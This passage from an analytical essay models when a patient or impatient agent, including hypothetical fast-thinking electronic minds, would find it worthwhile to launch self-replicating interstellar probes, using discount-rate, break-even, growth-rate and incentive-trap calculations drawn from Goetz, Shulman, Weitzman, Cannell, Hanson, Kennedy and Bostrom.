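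In Goetz's model, the colonists hold no stars at t = 0, so they have no option of staying at a home star. At his discount rate, a, one star kept for ever is worth 1/a, or about 14.4 years of its output. His expansion is worth about 720,667 star-years of output, some 50,000 times as much (calculated from his model). Part of the difference comes from starting at the crowded centre of the galaxy, where the colonists hold 12,000 stars after ten years. Near the Sun, where there are about 0.004 stars per cubic light-year, a sphere ten light-years in radius contains only about 17.

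A similar calculation for the Sun's neighbourhood uses a sphere. If expansion proceeds smoothly in all directions at speed v, in light-years per year, through space with n stars per cubic light-year, the agent holds (4/3)πnv³t³ new stars after t years. Discounting their output at rate r and dividing by the value of one home star, 1/r, gives

value of expansion ÷ value of home = 8πn(v/r)³

With n = 0.004 and r = 7 percent, the expansion is worth about 290 times as much as home at the speed of light and 0.3 times as much at a tenth of that speed. With r = 2 percent, it is worth about 12,600 times as much at the speed of light and 13 times as much at a tenth of it. Halving the speed or doubling the discount rate divides the value by eight.

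These ratios include each star's output from the moment a probe arrives. If the agent benefits only from results sent back by radio, the signal's travel time reduces the ratio for light-speed probes from 290 to about 37. Construction would reduce it further. If each colony produced nothing for its first 31 years, the time Armstrong and Sandberg's plan allows for dismantling Mercury, the ratio would be about 4. The formula also overstates the ratio for slow probes, because it counts fractions of a star at distances closer than the nearest real star.

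But even a ratio of 0.3 is a large gain. Expansion at a tenth of light speed adds 30 percent to the present value of everything the agent could get from its home star, and launching each of the first probes takes the energy the Sun puts out in about 14 nanoseconds. Expansion would have to be worth more than the home star only if the agent had to give up the star to expand.

In *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney uses a similar model to ask whether anyone can predictably improve the far future. In the model, humanity settles other stars indefinitely, so the value at stake grows roughly with the cube of time. That value is discounted for a constant yearly chance that some outside event cancels whatever difference an action made, rather than for impatience. The mathematics is the same as for a selfish agent that discounts only for danger.

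### The return on one mission

An agent would first have to decide whether to pay for one probe, and treating expansion as smooth obscures that decision. Shulman's discount table gives the fraction of a future benefit's value that remains after discounting for various delays.

| Delay (years) | 0.1% a year | 3% a year | 7% a year | 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
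| 50 | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.027 | 0.0052 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.048 | 7.1 × 10^−4 | 2.7 × 10^−5 |
| 500 | 0.61 | 2.4 × 10^−7 | 1.7 × 10^−16 | 1.3 × 10^−23 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 5.9 × 10^−14 | 3.0 × 10^−32 | 1.8 × 10^−46 |
| 5,000 | 0.0067 | 7.2 × 10^−67 | 2.6 × 10^−158 | 1.6 × 10^−229 |

(Shulman multiplies by 1 − r for each year, which discounts slightly more steeply than e^(−rt).)

The figures in the lower right of the table seem to rule out any slow mission. *Organizing and financing interstellar space projects* (2011) reaches the same conclusion at a much lower rate. With a capital cost of only 1 percent a year, a project that takes 1,000 years must return 20,959 times the original investment to break even. According to the paper, this would put off even the most reckless investors. Its argument concerns enormous one-way ships that would send little or nothing home, and the conclusion is hard to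 dispute for those ships.

A self-replicating probe could do far better than 20,959. If launching it takes 5.5 × 10^18 joules and it builds a full set of collectors around a star like the Sun, the colony has about 1.2 × 10^34 joules a year, roughly 2 × 10^15 times the launch energy. Shulman expects the colony to send back information that takes a great deal of computing to produce, such as scientific results, designs and entertainment. He concludes that one mission, or a handful, would pay off at current market interest rates. A probe travelling at a tenth of light speed could comfortably justify the energy it uses, while at 1 percent of light speed or less the agent would need a low discount rate or very fast construction.

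The break-even rate, r*, puts a number on this. At r* the two sides of the launch inequality are equal, so

r*·e^(r*T) = φF/C

This can't be solved with ordinary algebra, but a computer can solve it instantly. The table below assumes that the colony's output is one Sun's worth of energy and that all of it counts as a benefit to the sender (φ = 1). All the rates are calculated from the model.

| Cost of the mission (C) | First return after 50 years | After 500 years | After 5,000 years |
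|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 × 10^18 J | 71% | 7.6% | 0.80% |
| A thousand times more | 58% | 6.2% | 0.67% |
| A million times more | 44% | 4.9% | 0.53% |
| A day of the Sun's output | 16% | 2.0% | 0.24% |

A fast probe to the nearest star would need a little less than 50 years, including construction. At a break-even discount rate of 71 percent, an agent that cared only half as much about each year as about the one before would still launch. A delay of about 500 years corresponds to a probe travelling at 1 percent of light speed, and a delay of about 5,000 years to one travelling at 0.1 percent.

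Across each row of the table, a tenfold longer delay cuts the break-even rate to about a tenth. Down each column, a millionfold increase in cost cuts it by less than 40 percent, because the cost affects r* only through its logarithm. Reducing the captured share, the fraction of the colony's output that benefits the sender, to a millionth has the same effect as a millionfold increase in cost. For a nearby star, large errors in the estimated cost would therefore rarely change the decision, but the length of the delay easily could.

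The figures support Shulman's conclusion about speed. A probe sent to Proxima Centauri at a tenth of light speed returns its first results after about 77 years, including 31 for construction and 4 for the signal, and breaks even at an annual rate of 47 percent. At 1 percent of light speed, it takes about 455 years and breaks even at 8.3 percent. That is still above 7 percent, but the margin disappears if research and construction at home take much more energy than the launch.

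The discount rate also limits how far away an agent would send probes. At 7 percent, the agent would wait at most about 540 years for a mission's return, even if launch energy were the only cost. With fast probes and the same construction time, this reaches stars up to about 255 light-years away. A sphere of that radius contains nearly 300,000 stars but is a tiny part of the galaxy. A probe to a star 75,000 light-years away would be worthwhile only at a discount rate below about 0.03 percent.

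*Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) reaches a similar view with a different argument. It assumes that intelligent beings live for a few millennia at most, and that they care less about exploring a star the longer they must wait for news of it. It argues that they would want probes that could visit the neighbouring systems, but would have no demand for probes that could copy themselves without end.

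That conclusion doesn't follow if the colonies make their own choices. A colony that discounts at 7 percent also has neighbours within 255 light-years and the same reasons to send probes to them. A chain of agents, each looking only a few centuries ahead, could cross the galaxy without anyone planning it. The original sender wouldn't pay for the later launches, but it would gain from them only if their results reached it before discounting made them negligible.

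So an agent that discounts at ordinary market rates should send a fast probe to a nearby star if it would capture more than a tiny share of the output and has no better use for the energy at home. The second condition is hard to meet, because Shulman himself expects that robotic industry in an untouched solar system could double its capital in months, and even 71 percent a year is slow by comparison.

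### Uncertainty about the rate

All these figures assume that the agent knows its future discount rate. It may not, particularly if that rate depends on danger or the return on capital, both of which could change greatly over a thousand years. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, showed that this uncertainty makes distant returns worth more than they would be if discounted at the average rate.

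He had in mind long-term environmental projects, such as slowing climate change. He argues that an investor should average the discount factors, e^(−rt), rather than the rates. Suppose an agent thinks the right rate for all future years is either 1 percent or 7 percent, with equal probability. The average rate is 4 percent. The table, calculated from Weitzman's formula, shows how discounting affects a benefit of one unit.

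| Years until the benefit | Worth now at 1% | Worth now at 7% | Average | Single rate that gives this average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 3.6% |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.030 | 0.32 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.00091 | 0.18 | 1.7% |
| 500 | 0.0067 | 6.3 × 10^−16 | 0.0034 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.5 × 10^−5 | 4.0 × 10^−31 | 2.3 × 10^−5 | 1.07% |

If an agent thinks discount rates of 1 percent and 7 percent are equally likely, the 7 percent case adds almost nothing to the average present value of a payoff more than a few centuries away. The average is then about half the present value at 1 percent. The effective discount rate therefore starts at the average of the two rates and falls towards the lowest rate the agent considers possible.

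Uncertainty about the discount rate can reverse the decision on a mission whose first return takes 1,000 years. If the rate is known to be 4 percent, the mission in the first row of the break-even table is worth about a fifth of its cost. If the rate is equally likely to be 1 or 7 percent, the mission is worth about 4.5 trillion times its cost (calculated from the model). Nearly all of that value comes from the possibility that the future is safe or that capital is scarce enough to make waiting worthwhile.

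The agent gets the opposite answer if, instead of discounting the benefit back to today, it calculates how much the cost would have grown if invested until the benefit arrived. Averaging those future amounts gives most weight to the case with the highest return, so the effective rate rises towards 7 percent. Gollier and Weitzman (2009), in *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?*, found that both calculations leave out how much the agent would value an extra unit in each case. In the high-return case, it would usually be much richer later and need the extra unit less. When they included this for an agent that plans its spending optimally, the two methods agreed and the effective rate declined towards the lowest possible one.

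Their result requires lasting uncertainty. If rates fluctuate around a known average, the high and low years largely cancel out over a long wait. Weitzman adds that a known high rate in the near future still applies in full. If the agent is sure of 7 percent for the next 500 years, everything after that is discounted by a factor of about 10^15 before the uncertainty can help. Shulman similarly says of theft and war that the hope of a stable regime helps only if stability might come before the investment has lost almost all its value.

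The argument is most convincing when applied to danger. *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (2017) describes one form of Weitzman's problem in which the decision-maker faces a constant yearly risk of death but doesn't know how large it is. An agent considering a mission is in much the same position, because it cannot know whether its civilisation will be stable for a million years or prone to collapse every few centuries. It should judge very late returns mainly by the stable case, since in the other case it will probably not survive to collect them.

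Goetz's claim that the exponential always wins also fails under some kinds of uncertainty. In gamma discounting, which *The Weitzman Premium on the Social Cost of Carbon* (2025) summarises, the possible rates follow a gamma distribution, a bell-like curve with a long upper tail and no values below zero. If the distribution has shape α and rate parameter β, the average discount factor after t years is (β/(β + t))^α. The effective rate starts at the average, α/β, and falls towards zero, while the discount factor shrinks only as a power of time. Expansion through a sphere grows as the cube of time, so the discounted total has no finite limit when α is 4 or less, which happens whenever the standard deviation of the rate is at least half its average (calculated from the formula). In a real galaxy, growth would stop when the stars ran out, but an agent this unsure of its discount rate would still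 find most of the value of expansion in the distant future.

None of this applies to an agent that knows its pure time preference is high. It has no doubt about how little it cares for later years, so its effective discount rate stays the same.

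## Whether faster thinking makes an agent less patient

A person experiences one subjective year per calendar year, so a human discount rate is the same whether measured in subjective or calendar time. A mind running on fast electronics might experience many subjective years per calendar year. Goetz assumed that a mind running a hundred times faster would discount according to subjective time.

Jacob Cannell's *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* (2011), an essay connecting the speed of thought with the Fermi paradox, considers far larger speed-ups. He estimates that a brain needs about a thousand neuron cycles to produce one second of thought, and that neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second. An electronic mind of similar design would need about as many cycles, but its circuits could run billions a second. It would think about a million times faster than a person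 (a speed-up, s, of 10^6) and experience a year about every thirty seconds.

To this mind, everything outside would seem a million times slower. Light would cover 300 metres in a subjective second, roughly the speed of a jet airliner, and a message to a distant website would take a day or two. A signal from a colony at Proxima Centauri could arrive no sooner than 8.4 years after launch, or 8.4 million subjective years. Cannell also describes a billionfold speed-up, at which light would cover only 30 centimetres in a subjective second (he mistakenly prints 300).

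Most of the essay is about culture. Languages and customs drift apart when messages travel slowly compared with thought, and Cannell expects the same to happen among fast minds, even on one planet. Light-years would also seem far longer to fast minds than they do to us, so he expects civilisations to build smaller and faster computers rather than colonise other stars.

### Discounting by subjective time

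For a long wait to count a million times more heavily to a fast mind, the agent must discount by subjective time. If ρ (rho) is its discount rate per subjective year, its calendar rate is

r = s × ρ

With a millionfold speed-up and a discount rate ρ of 1 percent per subjective year, an agent's calendar discount rate r is 10,000, or a million percent a year. A benefit loses 63 percent of its value every 53 minutes of calendar time. The cheapest fifty-year mission in the break-even table is worthwhile at calendar rates up to 71 percent, so this agent would launch it only if ρ were below about 7 × 10^−7 per subjective year. At that rate, a benefit would take almost a million subjective years to lose half its value.

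The figures in the table below are calculated from the model for the same mission.

| Speed-up (s) | Calendar rate at 1% per subjective year | Longest wait the agent would accept at that rate | Highest subjective rate that allows a fifty-year mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3,990 years | 71% |
| 100 | 100% | 35 years | 0.71% |
| 1,000 | 1,000% | 3.3 years | 0.071% |
| 10^6 | 10^6% | 23 hours | 7.1 × 10^−5% |
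| 10^9 | 10^9% | 61 seconds | 7.1 × 10^−8% |

At a discount rate of 1 percent per subjective year, the fifty-year mission stops being worthwhile at a speed-up of 71. Above about 400, no star is close enough, even if the colony could start transmitting the moment the probe arrived. If fast minds do discount this way, expansion is not worthwhile for them even when probes are cheap.

### The next generation of hardware

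However, such a mind would hardly invest at home either. Cannell imagines nanotechnology that could replace a generation of computer hardware in eight hours. At a billionfold speed-up, he notes, that would still be about a million subjective years. At 1 percent per subjective year, a benefit that far away is worth about 10^−3,963 of its full value (calculated from the formula). The agent would run its existing computers until they wore out, because it would give up no more than that fraction of its resources for an upgrade that doubled its output for ever.

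The civilisations in the essay instead upgrade constantly, so they must either discount by far less than 1 percent per subjective year or discount over time measured in some other way.

This objection doesn't show that they would send probes. An agent with an intermediate rate would wait eight hours for a better computer but not fifty years for a star. At a billionfold speed-up, it would pay 1 percent of everything it has for an eight-hour doubling if ρ were below about 5 × 10^−6, while the star requires a ρ below 7 × 10^−10. But the gap between those limits comes from the difference between eight hours and fifty years, and is just as wide in calendar terms for a slow mind. If each hardware generation took two years, the highest calendar rate for the upgrade would be about 230 percent, only three times the star's 71 percent. (All these limits are calculated from the model.)

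When a commenter questioned the link between subjective time and discounting, Cannell replied that he had not meant to imply one. He said that returns on better chips would seem just as slow to a fast mind as returns on space travel. He called his case economic and said that he should perhaps delete the sentence about how long the journey would feel. His remaining claim, that investment at home always earns a higher return, does not depend on the speed of thought.

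### Lifetime, danger and impatience

The same commenter suggested that an agent's natural discount rate depends on how long it expects to live and how far ahead it can predict. Cannell tended to agree, but thought it hard to show that this must always be true. Another commenter granted that thinking a million times faster would make a mind very impatient, but thought that living a million times longer would probably offset this.

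The arithmetic supports the second commenter if danger is the only reason to discount. If a mind's hardware lasts 1,000 calendar years on average, its risk of destruction is 0.1 percent per calendar year, however fast it thinks. At a millionfold speed-up, the mind can expect a billion subjective years of life, with a one-in-a-billion risk of destruction in each, so the fifty-year mission is easily worthwhile.

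Some minds, however, may wear out after a certain amount of subjective time. Robin Hanson has studied a possible society of "ems", human minds copied into software. On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, he estimated that a typical em would run about 1,000 times faster than a person and would need to retire after roughly a subjective century, which is little more than a month of calendar time. In the magazine Extropy (1994), he had suggested that uploaded minds might go mad, or become less able to learn, after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years. Such an em could not stay awake until a colony's first results arrived, but it could store a young copy of itself to receive them. Whether it would benefit depends on whether it regards the copy as itself.

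Some dangers may also become more frequent as thinking gets faster. Faster thinking wouldn't change how often asteroids strike, but wars, thefts and revolutions among fast minds would probably happen at the pace of those minds. If owners lost 2 percent of their property this way every subjective year, then at a millionfold speed-up they would have to discount by two million percent a calendar year, however patient they were. Cannell expects that at a billionfold speed-up new civilisations would go through complex histories in moments, and thinks that global governments would be unlikely or impossible.

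This is probably the best reason to think that fast minds would neglect interstellar colonisation. It applies to an agent that shares its home system with others, and much less to one that controls the whole system. But even an agent in sole control would have to keep its goals stable for fifty million subjective years if it stayed awake at that speed.

Pure time preference is different, because the agent could apply it to either calendar time or subjective time. Human evidence can't show which a fast mind would use, because every measured rate comes from minds with a speed-up of 1. An agent that simply adds up its computation has no pure time preference, so in the absence of danger its ρ is zero and stays zero even if it thinks a million times faster.

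A commenter on *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* made this point with an imaginary AI that wants only paperclips and has no reason to mind waiting. Cannell replied that such simple maximisers were too improbable to be worth discussing, and that even they would improve their computers first. The agent considered here has a goal almost as simple, so Cannell's first objection does not apply. The agent also has a reason to think slowly, because faster computation uses more energy per operation.

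### Pausing and slowing down

An electronic mind need not always run at full speed. A commenter told Cannell that an AI travelling to Alpha Centauri could slow its subjective time until the journey seemed short enough. Another said that if watching a bullet cross the room became boring, the obvious response would be to sleep for a few milliseconds.

For a mind that discounts by subjective time, the ability to pause reverses the argument. The mind in the earlier example thinks a million times faster and discounts at 1 percent per subjective year. If it runs continuously, it values the whole future of its home star at only about 53 minutes of the star's output, because it cares so little about anything later. If it instead launches a probe, pauses for fifty years, and wakes with a second star whose output counts fully as its own, no time has passed by its own clock. It therefore doesn't discount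 for the wait, and it values the two stars at about 105 minutes of one star's output.

Even this mind should therefore send the probe and sleep, as long as the chance of losing everything while it sleeps is less than a half, which means a constant risk of up to about 1.4 percent a year (calculated from the model). By the same reasoning, it should keep sleeping while more colonies are on the way, much like the civilisations in the aestivation hypothesis. Discounting by subjective time makes a mind very impatient only if it has to stay awake.

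Pausing has drawbacks, though most look small. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that a mind running twice as fast needs about twice as much computing power but about the same amount of memory. A mind that slows down therefore needs less computing power but about as much memory, which it must maintain even while paused. Cannell puts the size of a mind at about 10^14 bytes, which a civilisation able to launch interstellar probes could presumably store easily.

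The agent also loses whatever it could have computed during the pause. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg 2019), a study of the economics, risks and ethics of time compression, credits Örjan Ekeberg with the point that time is a non-renewable resource. Any starlight the agent neither uses nor stores while asleep is lost permanently. But fifty years is only five billionths of the remaining life of a star that will shine for another 10 billion years. Rivals are a more serious problem, because those who stayed awake at a millionfold speed-up would have fifty million subjective years to defeat the sleeper's guards.

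### How large a fast mind can be

The speed of light also limits how large a fast mind can be. Cannell argues that at a billionfold speed-up, the core of a mind would have to fit inside something like a desktop computer, or signals would cross it too slowly for the mind to think as a unit.

A small, fast mind needs very little power. In Extropy, Hanson describes an upload with a body 7 millimetres tall that runs about 260 times faster than a person and uses about 16 watts. If power rises in proportion to speed, a millionfold speed-up would take about 60 kilowatts, so one such mind could use almost none of its home star's energy, let alone a second star's. An agent that could use a whole star's energy would have to be either an enormous number of fast minds or a single mind spread over a very large space.

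A signal would take about 17 minutes to cross a mind spread over a swarm of computers at Earth's distance from the Sun. People start new eye movements three or four times a second, according to Cannell. On these figures, if the large mind needed one signal crossing for each comparable decision, it would think at least 3,000 times more slowly than a person, and a fifty-year mission would seem to take less than a week.

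The members of a population of fast minds would think at different speeds and might disagree about distant projects, so whether the population launched a colonising mission would depend on how it made collective decisions. One commenter observed that trading machines already react so quickly they cannot usefully exchange information with equally fast machines more than a few kilometres away. That limits how the machines can coordinate, but it doesn't determine how far ahead the firms that own them plan.

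### Interest rates in a faster economy

Writing in Extropy, Hanson anticipated part of Cannell's argument. He wrote that, other things being equal, space colonisation would seem slower and more forbidding to a fast upload. Interest rates would also seem lower, which would make saving less attractive to anyone whose values stayed the same. At a speed-up of 1,000, an investment that returns 5 percent per calendar year returns only 0.005 percent per subjective year.

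Hanson added that if fast uploads could increase their wealth in proportion to their speed, market interest rates would rise too, and slower individuals would be much more tempted to save. A mind that had slowed down could then lend to the fast ones and earn a large return after what felt like a short wait.

He estimated on The Jim Rutt Show that an economy of ems might double every month, compared with every 15 years today. Monthly doubling is a continuous growth rate of about 830 percent per calendar year. A typical em would experience that as only 0.83 percent per subjective year, less than the 4.6 percent that people experience now (calculated from his figures). A mission that breaks even at 71 percent would return less than that economy, whether a fast mind or a slow one was choosing. Even an ordinary person with no pure time preference would do better to invest in the em economy and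 postpone the probe while the growth lasted.

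## Opportunity cost while the home economy is growing

A mission can be profitable and still be a mistake if the same resources would have earned more elsewhere. The opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best alternative the agent gives up. While the home economy doubles every few months or years, that alternative is more growth at home, so the decision depends on how long that growth can last.

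### Cannell's economic case

Cannell bases his case for staying at home on the replicator argument mentioned earlier. A rational replicator, he argues, takes the path with the highest expected rate of replication for the cost, and it can double its numbers sooner by making its hardware smaller, faster and more efficient. Chipmakers have achieved something similar for decades under Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing capacity doubles about every two years. A starship produces no copies until it arrives, and Cannell thinks it costs many orders of magnitude more than improving hardware. In *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, he concludes that the opportunity cost of an expedition to a nearby star vastly exceeds any realistic discounted return, and that this may never change.

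He supports this by noting that Antarctica is still almost empty, even though settling it would make economic sense long before settling the Moon and Mars, and settling those would make sense long before settling other stars.

The comparison with Antarctica is a good answer to the assumption that people will settle a place just because they can, but it applies less well to self-replicating probes. Settling Antarctica is expensive because people there need supplies from elsewhere, and it would add only about a tenth to the land humans already have. A probe uses local materials, and a second Sun-like star would double the agent's energy. Cannell is probably right that an agent would use the nearer planets first, but that only means it would colonise the stars last.

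He accepts something close to this himself. He thinks using most of the Earth's mass becomes rational only when Moore's-law-style growth stalls completely, so whether to expect interstellar travel depends on what happens after that.

### The growth-rate rule

In the investment model, the home growth rate, g, is the yearly rate at which one more unit of capital grows if the agent reinvests it at home. After T years the unit has become e^(gT) units. A mission has to beat that, so g acts as a discount rate even for an agent with no impatience at all. Comparing g with the mission's break-even rate, r*, gives a simple rule:

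- while g is above r*, capital does better at home;
- once g falls below r*, the agent should launch.

(The agent's own discount rate must be below r* too.)

For the cheapest mission, r* was 71 percent if the first return came after 50 years and 7.6 percent if it came after 500. An economy that doubles every six months grows at 139 percent a year, which beats the mission in both cases. An economy that doubles every five years grows at 14 percent a year, which beats the mission with a 500-year wait but not the one with a 50-year wait.

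The rule concerns the marginal return, the return on the next unit of capital, which can be very different from the average. Suppose a finished Dyson swarm earns its owner twenty times its construction cost every year. The average return is 2,000 percent, far above any mission's break-even rate. But the swarm already catches all the light, and another collector would only shade the ones behind it, so the marginal return is zero. Because investing more at home would earn nothing, the owner has a good reason to send a probe.

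### Whether home growth has to end

If g stayed above r* for ever, the agent would never launch. Known physics appears to prevent g from staying that high for long. *The future of growth* (Vinding 2017) collects several calculations of the limits. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 10^51 operations a second. Computers at the time performed about 10^10, and doubling every two years would close the gap in about 250 years. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman calculated that no civilisation could keep Moore's law going for more than 600 years, even if it expanded at the speed of light.

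Energy runs out on a similar timescale. Tom Murphy, also a physicist, considered growth of 2.3 percent a year, which multiplies energy use by ten every century. A civilisation growing at that rate would need the Sun's whole output within 1,350 years. Fusion reactors would not help, because they would soon have to produce more power than the Sun. Hanson applied the same reasoning to the whole economy. If it kept doubling every 15 years for 10,000 years, it would grow by a factor of 10^200. The galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living.

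Cannell doubted that such limits were final. He cited reversible computers, though these still use some energy, and quantum computers. Describing the state of 300 qubits, or quantum bits, takes about 10^90 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But measuring the qubits yields at most 300 ordinary bits, and known quantum algorithms give very large speed-ups only for particular kinds of problem.

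Cannell finally appealed to new physics. He suggested that advanced minds might re-engineer space-time, open wormholes or create new universes, and called it a failure of imagination to assume that they would hit a barrier and have to expand outwards slowly. A commenter replied that we only need to judge how likely this is, and that current physics may be wrong but deserves most of the probability. New physics might also make colonies more valuable, for instance by allowing more computation with bigger black holes, or it might make no difference to the choice. Only part of an already small probability therefore favours staying. Cannell thought that almost any new physics would favour growth at home, with faster-than-light travel as a possible exception.

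Caspar Oesterheld raised a related doubt with Vinding, that people have announced limits to growth before and innovation found ways round them. Vinding answers that those forecasts relied on estimates of food and natural resources, whereas the current ones rely on well-established physical laws. He doesn't rule out new universes, but notes that it is unclear whether anything from our world could expand into them or get anything back. That seems right, and we may reach practical limits much earlier than the ultimate ones. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, estimate that ordinary chip technology has room for only another 50-fold to 1,000-fold improvement. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* similarly concludes that gains from software, chip technology and chip production will eventually level off,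 possibly long before the physical limits, because successive improvements get harder.

### Getting stuck along the way

Growth could also stall without ending. The commenter who answered Cannell on new physics pointed out that some improvements in computing may be easy and others very hard. A civilisation would then make the easy ones quickly and spend most of its history stuck on the hard ones, where extra resources would help.

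For example, suppose ten improvements take a year each and the eleventh takes 100,000 years. The civilisation spends 99.99 percent of the total time working on the eleventh. Its computers don't improve during that wait, and once it has also used up the energy and materials at home, g is close to zero. Almost any mission then beats investing at home. If a second star's resources shortened the wait by only a tenth, the civilisation would get the eleventh improvement 10,000 years sooner.

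Cannell saw no benefit in this, because communication with a colony would be slow. But even a 20-year exchange of messages is short compared with a bottleneck of 100,000 years, and the colony could work on its own part of the problem and report when it had an answer. His objection is stronger for short bottlenecks, which may be over before the first probe arrives.

### Filling the home system

The number of doublings left at home limits the delay. Suppose the economy starts at about 20 terawatts, roughly humanity's present energy use, and grows until it uses the Sun's full output of 3.8 × 10^26 watts. That is growth by a factor of about 1.9 × 10^13, or 44 doublings. Each tenfold gain in computation per joule adds another 3.3 doublings, so the thousandfold gain at the top of the range given by Ho and colleagues adds ten.

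The economy currently doubles about every 15 years, but it could grow much faster if machines did all the work. Forethought's podcast interview *How fast is post AGI growth* estimates roughly one doubling a year for a self-replicating economy with free labour. *The industrial explosion* gives about the same figure for robot factories that use current physical technology. Shulman expects doublings within months, and Hanson has suggested that a new era of growth might double the economy about every 15 days. The table shows how long each pace could last.

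| Doubling time | Yearly growth rate (g) | Time to reach the Sun's full output | Time with a thousandfold efficiency gain as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 1,690% | 1.8 years | 2.2 years |
| 1 month | 830% | 3.7 years | 4.5 years |
| 1 year | 69% | 44 years | 54 years |
| 2 years | 35% | 88 years | 108 years |
| 15 years | 4.6% | 660 years | 810 years |
| 30 years | 2.3% | 1,320 years | 1,620 years |

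(All of these times are calculated from the number of doublings. The last row is close to Murphy's 1,350 years.)

Growth at home can delay a mission only briefly. Investing at home beats the cheapest fifty-year mission only if the economy doubles in less than about a year, and an economy growing that fast would reach the Sun's full output within 43 years. If the economy grows more slowly, the mission earns more than investment at home, and the agent should launch as soon as it can build the probe. Humanity's economy now grows far more slowly than the required 71 percent a year, and humanity sends no such probes because it doesn't know how to make them.

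Longer or more expensive missions have lower break-even rates, so growth can postpone them for longer. It can postpone the cheapest mission that takes 500 years by at most about 400 years, and a fifty-year mission that uses a whole day of the Sun's output by at most about 190 years. The thousandfold efficiency gain would lengthen each limit by about a quarter (all calculated from the model).

Even these figures overstate the delay, because the growth-rate rule assumes that growth will last as long as the mission does. An agent that owns the whole home system and can foresee the end of growth should launch earlier. At 20 terawatts, the lowest-energy mission uses about three days of the economy's energy, so the home system reaches the Sun's full output about three days late. If the economy doubles every year, waiting until it stops growing loses the agent 44 years of the colony's output.

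By this reckoning, a patient agent should launch once the mission costs less than about 1.4 doubling times' worth of current output. A mission that costs a million times more than the cheapest one would take 8,700 years of output at 20 terawatts, which is clearly too much. But if the economy doubles every year, the agent needs to wait only about 13 years before the cost is low enough. A mission that costs a day of the Sun's output should wait about 35 years. (These figures are also calculated from the model, with a captured share of 1.)

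A small investor in a large economy who can only just afford one probe today would do better to invest the money and buy many probes later, provided some stars are still unclaimed by then. The owner of the whole system gains nothing by saving up, because they will be able to afford probes to every nearby star anyway.

### Waiting for a faster ship

Technological growth can also make an agent wait by improving the ships themselves. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, described an incentive trap, in which voyagers keep putting off their departure because they expect a later, faster ship to overtake them. He showed that the trap has an end. If the trip would take τ₀ years at today's speed, and speed doubles every h years, a ship that leaves after t years arrives after

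t + τ₀ × 2^(−t/h) years

Waiting helps at first, because each year of waiting shortens the trip by more than a year. Once it shortens the trip by less than a year, leaving later means arriving later. The best time to leave is when the trip would take h/ln 2 years, or about 1.44 times the doubling time h.

Kennedy's example was Barnard's Star, about six light-years away. At 150 kilometres a second, the journey would take 12,000 years. The table below is calculated from the formula, with speed doubling every century.

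| Years waited before launch | Length of trip (years) | Years from now until arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| 300 | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| 500 | 375 | 875 |
| 638 | 144 | 782 |
| 800 | 47 | 847 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 1,012 |

This agrees with Kennedy's result, a wait of about 635 years followed by a 145-year trip, which Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes.

Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, found a much shorter doubling time. He compared a steam locomotive of 1804, at about one metre a second, with Voyager 1, at 17 kilometres a second. Over those 211 years, top speeds doubled about every 15 years. At that pace, waiting stops being useful once the trip would take less than about 22 years. For Alpha Centauri, the system that includes Proxima, that means travelling at about 20 percent of the speed of light. Heller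 also included the light-speed limit, which brings the best launch date forward a little because ships cannot keep doubling their speed.

Both results depend on a growth rate that nobody can know in advance. Heller warns that small changes in it have dramatic effects. Kennedy thinks long-run growth is resilient. One of his examples, reported in Centauri Dreams' *Growing Our Way to Centauri* (2006), is the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third of Europe's population. About 150 years later, European ships had reached America and trade was expanding again. But in *The Wait Calculation* (2013), Kennedy also warns that social forces hostile to growth develop alongside it. If growth slows, an agent that has been waiting for a faster ship may find that it should have left earlier.

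Waiting may also slow the progress that the agent is waiting for. A reader of Centauri Dreams recalled running a computation for a year on a $100,000 machine in 1982. A $400 home computer could later repeat the computation in less than two hours. He could have waited for better computers because other people kept buying the slow ones. If everyone had waited, sales would have collapsed and the improvements would have stopped. If no one else is building starships, the agent may have to launch slow ones to learn how to make faster ones.

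The wait calculation matters less once probes are fast and need little energy. Armstrong and Sandberg's slowest design travels at half the speed of light, and a probe at 99 percent of the speed of light would reach Proxima only about four years sooner. The agent should therefore wait no more than about four years for the faster design. It can also launch both. If the later probe overtakes the earlier one, the agent loses only the energy spent on the earlier probe, which is a tiny fraction of a second of sunlight.

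### What a delay costs

For an agent that doesn't discount, a delay of a few decades or centuries is a very large loss in absolute terms but a very small one in relative terms. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated the absolute loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. He assumed 10^13 stars, each able to power 10^42 operations a second. Those figures imply that a century's delay loses about 3 × 10^64 operations, enough to simulate about 10^38 human lives.

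But galaxies last for billions of years. If a colony's star will shine for another 10 billion years, a century's delay loses one hundred-millionth of the total, and waiting the 44 years that home growth might take loses less than half of that. Bostrom calculated that reducing the risk of losing the whole future by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, so a century's delay matters no more than a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point of risk.

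Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should put safety far ahead of speed. The same arithmetic applies to a patient, selfish agent that expects to survive and benefit from its colonies. If another century of preparation makes a mission even slightly more likely to succeed, the agent should wait. But if it faces a 0.1 percent chance each year of losing everything, waiting a century carries a risk of almost 10 percent. The expected loss is about ten million times the value of the starlight it would miss by waiting.

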